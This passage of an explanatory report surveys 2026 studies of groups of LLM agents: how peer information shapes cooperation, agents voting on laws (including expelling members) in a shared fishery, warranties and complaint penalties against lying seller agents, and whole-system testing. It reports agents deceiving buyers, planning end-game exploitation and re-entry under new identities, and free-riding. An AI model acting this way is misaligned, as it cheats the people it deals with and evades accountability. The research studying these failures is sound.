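An operator who can't retrain the agents or change their payoffs may still control what they know about each other. Ilami and Heydari tested this in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), using ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, that played six games for 20 rounds each. By default, an agent knew its own history and one fact about the group's previous round, such as the total contribution. The researchers then added links, each letting one agent see another's past choices but not its earnings. With 90 links, every agent could see the past choices of all the others.

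| Game | Group's score, no links | Group's score, 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option that may pay everyone more | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Choosing numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt that needs all ten hunters | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods that pay only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Going to a bar that is unpleasant when crowded | 192 | 125 |

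More information improved outcomes in the first two games, made no clear overall difference in the stag hunt, and worsened outcomes in the other three games.

The public goods game shows how large the effect can be. Each agent contributes up to 20 tokens per round, the pool grows fivefold, and all ten agents share it equally. Each token therefore returns 0.5 to the agent that gives it and 5 to the group as a whole. On the table's scale, which counts later rounds slightly less, the group would score about 2,570 if no agent ever contributed and 12,830 if every agent always contributed all its tokens. The two actual scores correspond to average contributions of about 13 tokens when agents saw nothing of their peers and fewer than 6 when they saw everything.

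Ilami and Heydari attribute the pattern to copying. In five of the games, agents moved towards what the peers they observed had done, and in the bar game they moved away from it. Copying spreads whatever behaviour is common or attractive, which helps the group when one agent discovers a better option, but in the public goods game it mainly spread low contributions. In the bar game, agents that react to the same history tend to stay away together and then return together. With full information, they scored slightly less than the 128 they would have earned by staying at home every night.

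The agents may have imitated free-riders, or they may have contributed less to avoid being exploited by them, and the data would look much the same. Either way, they had no good response to free-riding. Unlike the users of Ostrom's lasting commons, they could not penalise a free-rider, and contributing less in protest also hurt the other contributors.

The arrangement of the links also mattered. Among networks with 40 links, the worst in all three harmful games was two close-knit groups joined by a narrow bridge. It scored 13% to 33% below the best network. In theories of human cooperation, such clusters can protect cooperators from free-riders. Ilami and Heydari suggest that here the agents in each cluster settled into their own bad habits, which the rest of the network could not correct.

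These results all come from one small model, and the researchers adjusted the games in trial runs until information could make a difference. The split between the three games with a decline and the three without would arise by chance one time in 20. The public goods result is much stronger on its own, but another model might copy generosity instead.

If the result holds more widely, hiding agents' choices from their peers need not reduce human oversight, because the operator can still keep a full record. But it would remove the information agents need to punish free-riders or avoid dishonest partners. The operator would also have to separate peers' choices from facts about the task, so that agents could still share the facts. The groups that chose between job candidates failed because they shared too few.

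### Agents that write their own laws

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing the rules changed the collective results, even though the agents' preferences, identities and payoff instructions stayed the same.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tested this with five agents that shared a fishery and each needed seven fish per round to survive. After each harvest, the agents could propose laws written as short computer programs, for instance to limit catches, fine offenders or share out savings. A checker tested each proposal and showed voters what it would do. Laws that won a majority took effect automatically. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, with 40 runs for each figure.

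| Fish the lake can hold | Sustainable catch at the end (five agents need 35) | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points, or nine more runs out of 40. The difference is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for the study's six comparisons, so the result is encouraging but tentative. When fish were scarce, laws hardly helped.

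In the harshest case, a catch of 28 feeds exactly four agents. The group could have survived by removing one member early, and agents proposed laws to do this. But across all three cases, only 1.6% of the proposals that named an agent to be removed passed. Of the 118 such proposals in the harshest case, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, which was more than necessary, and only one of those passed.

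The votes depended heavily on presentation. When voters repeatedly considered one real law in slightly different forms, 8% approved it if the preview named the agent that would be removed immediately, and 55% approved it if the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their stated reasons, so they had not overlooked it. This should worry a principal whose agent belongs to such a group, because a small change in the ballot could decide whether the other agents vote to expel it.

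Two other changes worked better than self-government alone in the harshest case. Letting the agents reason at length raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, but the successful groups always removed members, which the study does not count as starvation. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units also raised survival to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. The reserve could have covered a shortfall of seven units per round for the whole game, but the agents still failed in 29 of 40 runs, so scarcity was not their only problem.

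### Warranties

A warranty can counter a race to the bottom like the one among contract reviewers, because it makes a seller pay for false claims. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated shop where GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. Only the seller knew the product's quality. At the prices the platform set, a seller made 4 on a high-quality product sold honestly, 1 on a low-quality product sold honestly, and 6 on a low-quality product sold as high-quality.

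In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also attach a warranty by depositing 8. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge a warranted product, and received the deposit if the seller had lied. A lie about a warranted product earned the seller 6 if no buyer challenged it and 6 − 8 = −2 if one did. If buyers challenge a fraction *q* of these lies, lying earns 6 − 8*q* on average, which is less than the 4 an honest seller earns once *q* exceeds one quarter.

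Warranties cut the average number of fraudulent sales per run from 45.8 to 14.0. Overall sales rose from 357 to 462, buyers' total benefit nearly doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. Honest sellers gain because a warranty makes their claims believable. It ties up a deposit but costs sellers nothing else unless they lie.

Ratings alone are especially weak at the end of a game, because the prospect of losing future sales doesn't deter a seller that is about to leave. When Lei and colleagues asked sellers about their plans in the market without warranties, every seller intended to exploit the final rounds. On average, 63% also showed an intention to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. A deposit deters lying in every round, including the last.

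The researchers then pressured the sellers with messages about rising platform fees, debts or a price war. With warranties, fraudulent sales averaged 0 under the threat of higher fees and 1 under debt. In the price war they averaged 8.0, not much lower than the 9.8 without warranties. Lei and colleagues suggest that warranties fail when competition reduces profit margins. But the platform fixed all the prices, so the price war seems to have existed only in the messages, and lying was no more profitable than before. The increase in fraud may therefore come from a flaw in how GPT-4o responds to talk of a price war. It could also be partly chance, because each condition had only five runs and results differed widely between them.

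A warranty also works only if the buyer can discover poor quality soon enough to make a claim. It therefore works better for a product with visible defects than for a contract review whose mistakes appear years later.

### Penalties based on complaints

Often the platform can't check sellers' claims and sees only complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation. They simulated markets with 30 competing sellers and real product catalogues, in which agents running on four models wrote the listings. Even when the agents were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false.

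The platform gives each seller a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, and sellers with better reputations get more customers. If a share *D* of a seller's buyers complain, the seller's reputation falls by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

The number *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. The tolerance *τ* protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Satisfied buyers complained about 5% of the time, and the researchers set *τ* at 7.5%, so an honest seller usually lost nothing. The number *λ* increases the penalty for sellers with good reputations, because buyers check their claims less carefully and so complain less often when cheated. With *λ* at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with no reputation left.

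Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 91% under a flat penalty without a tolerance, and 96% under two established reputation systems. Dishonest sellers lost customers, so fewer buyers fell for false claims.

The penalty alone, however, barely changed what the sellers wrote. They did not connect their lost sales with their own false claims. Their behaviour changed only when Yang and colleagues added a short note after each round in which an agent's rating had fallen. The note asked the agent to reconsider what it had recently changed, without mentioning honesty. When agents kept this lesson in memory, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Explaining the penalty in the instructions helped much less, and a neutral note with the same timing had no effect.

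So the rule protected buyers, but only a change on the sellers' side made them honest. A platform may not be able to impose that change on other companies' agents, although a seller that is losing sales has a reason to adopt it. The rule also fails if cheated buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, because any penalty based on complaints would then punish honest sellers almost as much as liars.

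### Rules first or models first?

A growing number of researchers argue that safety work has focused too much on individual models. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make this case in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They point out that agents already share codebases, databases and computing power, and that individually aligned agents can still exhaust these resources. They want researchers to study groups of agents as governed systems and to borrow from the sanctions, norms and policies that human societies have developed. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes from its experiments that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent these failures by themselves.

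The best argument for this view comes from structural failures such as the safety-check example, where a developer of public-spirited agents would lose customers to its rivals. A rule that binds everyone would prevent this. Human societies work this way too. Anthropic notes that courts and peer review change the incentives so that others catch misplaced trust, even though they do not make people better judges of the truth. Agents currently have no reputation at stake and no recourse to courts.

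There is also a strong case for starting with the model, because better models have removed several failures with no change in the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap between teams and single agents in consultancy work, and Mythos 5 agents made peace in a conflict that older models fought to the end. Another Anthropic experiment compared the two approaches more directly. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some formed their own teams, some received fixed roles, and some worked under an agent that acted as chief executive. These arrangements made little difference to the results, but the choice of model made a large difference. Groups of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, and completed few of them, while groups running on newer models completed most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and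 Mythos Preview agents did this largely by avoiding files that others in their group were working on. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes accepted.

That experiment is a weak test of institutions because its arrangements were only instructions, with no rewards or penalties behind them. But even rules with real consequences depend on agents to adopt them and respond to them. Yang and colleagues' sellers ignored a penalty that was losing them customers, and the fishing agents voted down laws that could have saved them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* also cites formal results showing that rules alone can't secure the best outcome when whoever writes them can't foresee every situation. An agent with good judgement can act well in situations the rules don't cover. And when a developer improves a model, all its copies improve,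 including those that meet where nobody has the authority to make rules.

More capable models are not always more considerate. Anthropic warns that greater skill lets an agent use force sooner. More capable models herd less, but better reasoning can also help an agent work out how to profit from free-riding. Some remedies change neither the model nor the rules. For example, groups of GovSim agents lasted longer with a "what if everyone did this?" reminder added to their memories.

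Improving the model is a more direct remedy for hidden flaws than changing the rules, and it requires no enforcement. Changing the rules to fix a structural failure is partly a political task, because whoever writes them decides whose interests count. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values built into these institutions as long as they bear the consequences. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) likewise calls for legitimate human authority over a group's objectives and the risks it may take.

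### Testing whole populations

Developers can't choose between these remedies without first seeing the failure, and they can't predict when one will occur from a list of known risks. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that such a list can't show whether a harm appears only above a certain number of agents, or whether a small change in how they interact would suppress it. Answering either question requires experiments on groups of agents.

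In the Australian government's August 2026 study, Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system as well as its components. An organisation should assemble all the agents, configured as they will be in use, together with their infrastructure in a closed environment that closely resembles the real one. It should then let them interact over many rounds, because collective failures take time to develop and spread. Question-and-answer tests will generally miss these failures.

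Such tests quickly become expensive. Ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a group can include copies of the same model, and replacing one member was enough to ruin the shared fishery in some of the experiments described earlier. Results from small groups may not hold for large ones. Detecting rare failures also takes many repetitions, since a failure that occurs in one run out of 40 has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 120 runs.

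Researchers have found ways to predict some group behaviour without running all the agents together. Developers can test each strategy program used by Willis and colleagues on every possible history of the other players' choices and see exactly when it stops cooperating. Researchers can also predict how opinions or posts will spread through a large population by measuring a single agent's responses. These shortcuts suit simple, repeated choices but are less useful for agents that negotiate, remember one another and write code, which still have to be tested in full interactions.

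AI companies have begun to run such experiments. Anthropic has published tests of its own models in groups, but presents them as a way to start a discussion about the risks, not as a standard models must meet before release. Reid and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, devotes much more space to agents than the first edition did and warns that interactions between agents add further risks.

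Who can run a full test depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- **One organisation governs every agent.** It can assemble the whole system, test it, and change or stop any part of it.
- **Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules**, as in a marketplace. No member can inspect or change the others' agents on its own, so testing and enforcement depend on what they have agreed.
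- **Agents meet on the open internet.** No central authority exists, and failures can involve whole populations. Protection depends on public infrastructure and collective action that no single organisation controls.

The study advises companies to work out which setting a planned system belongs to, choose controls that fit, and then decide whether to deploy it at all. It also advises them to keep governing the system after deployment and to recognise which risks they cannot control. For governments, the study identifies who could act on each risk and which risks no existing body can address. It makes no policy recommendations, and its publication does not commit the Australian government to any course of action.
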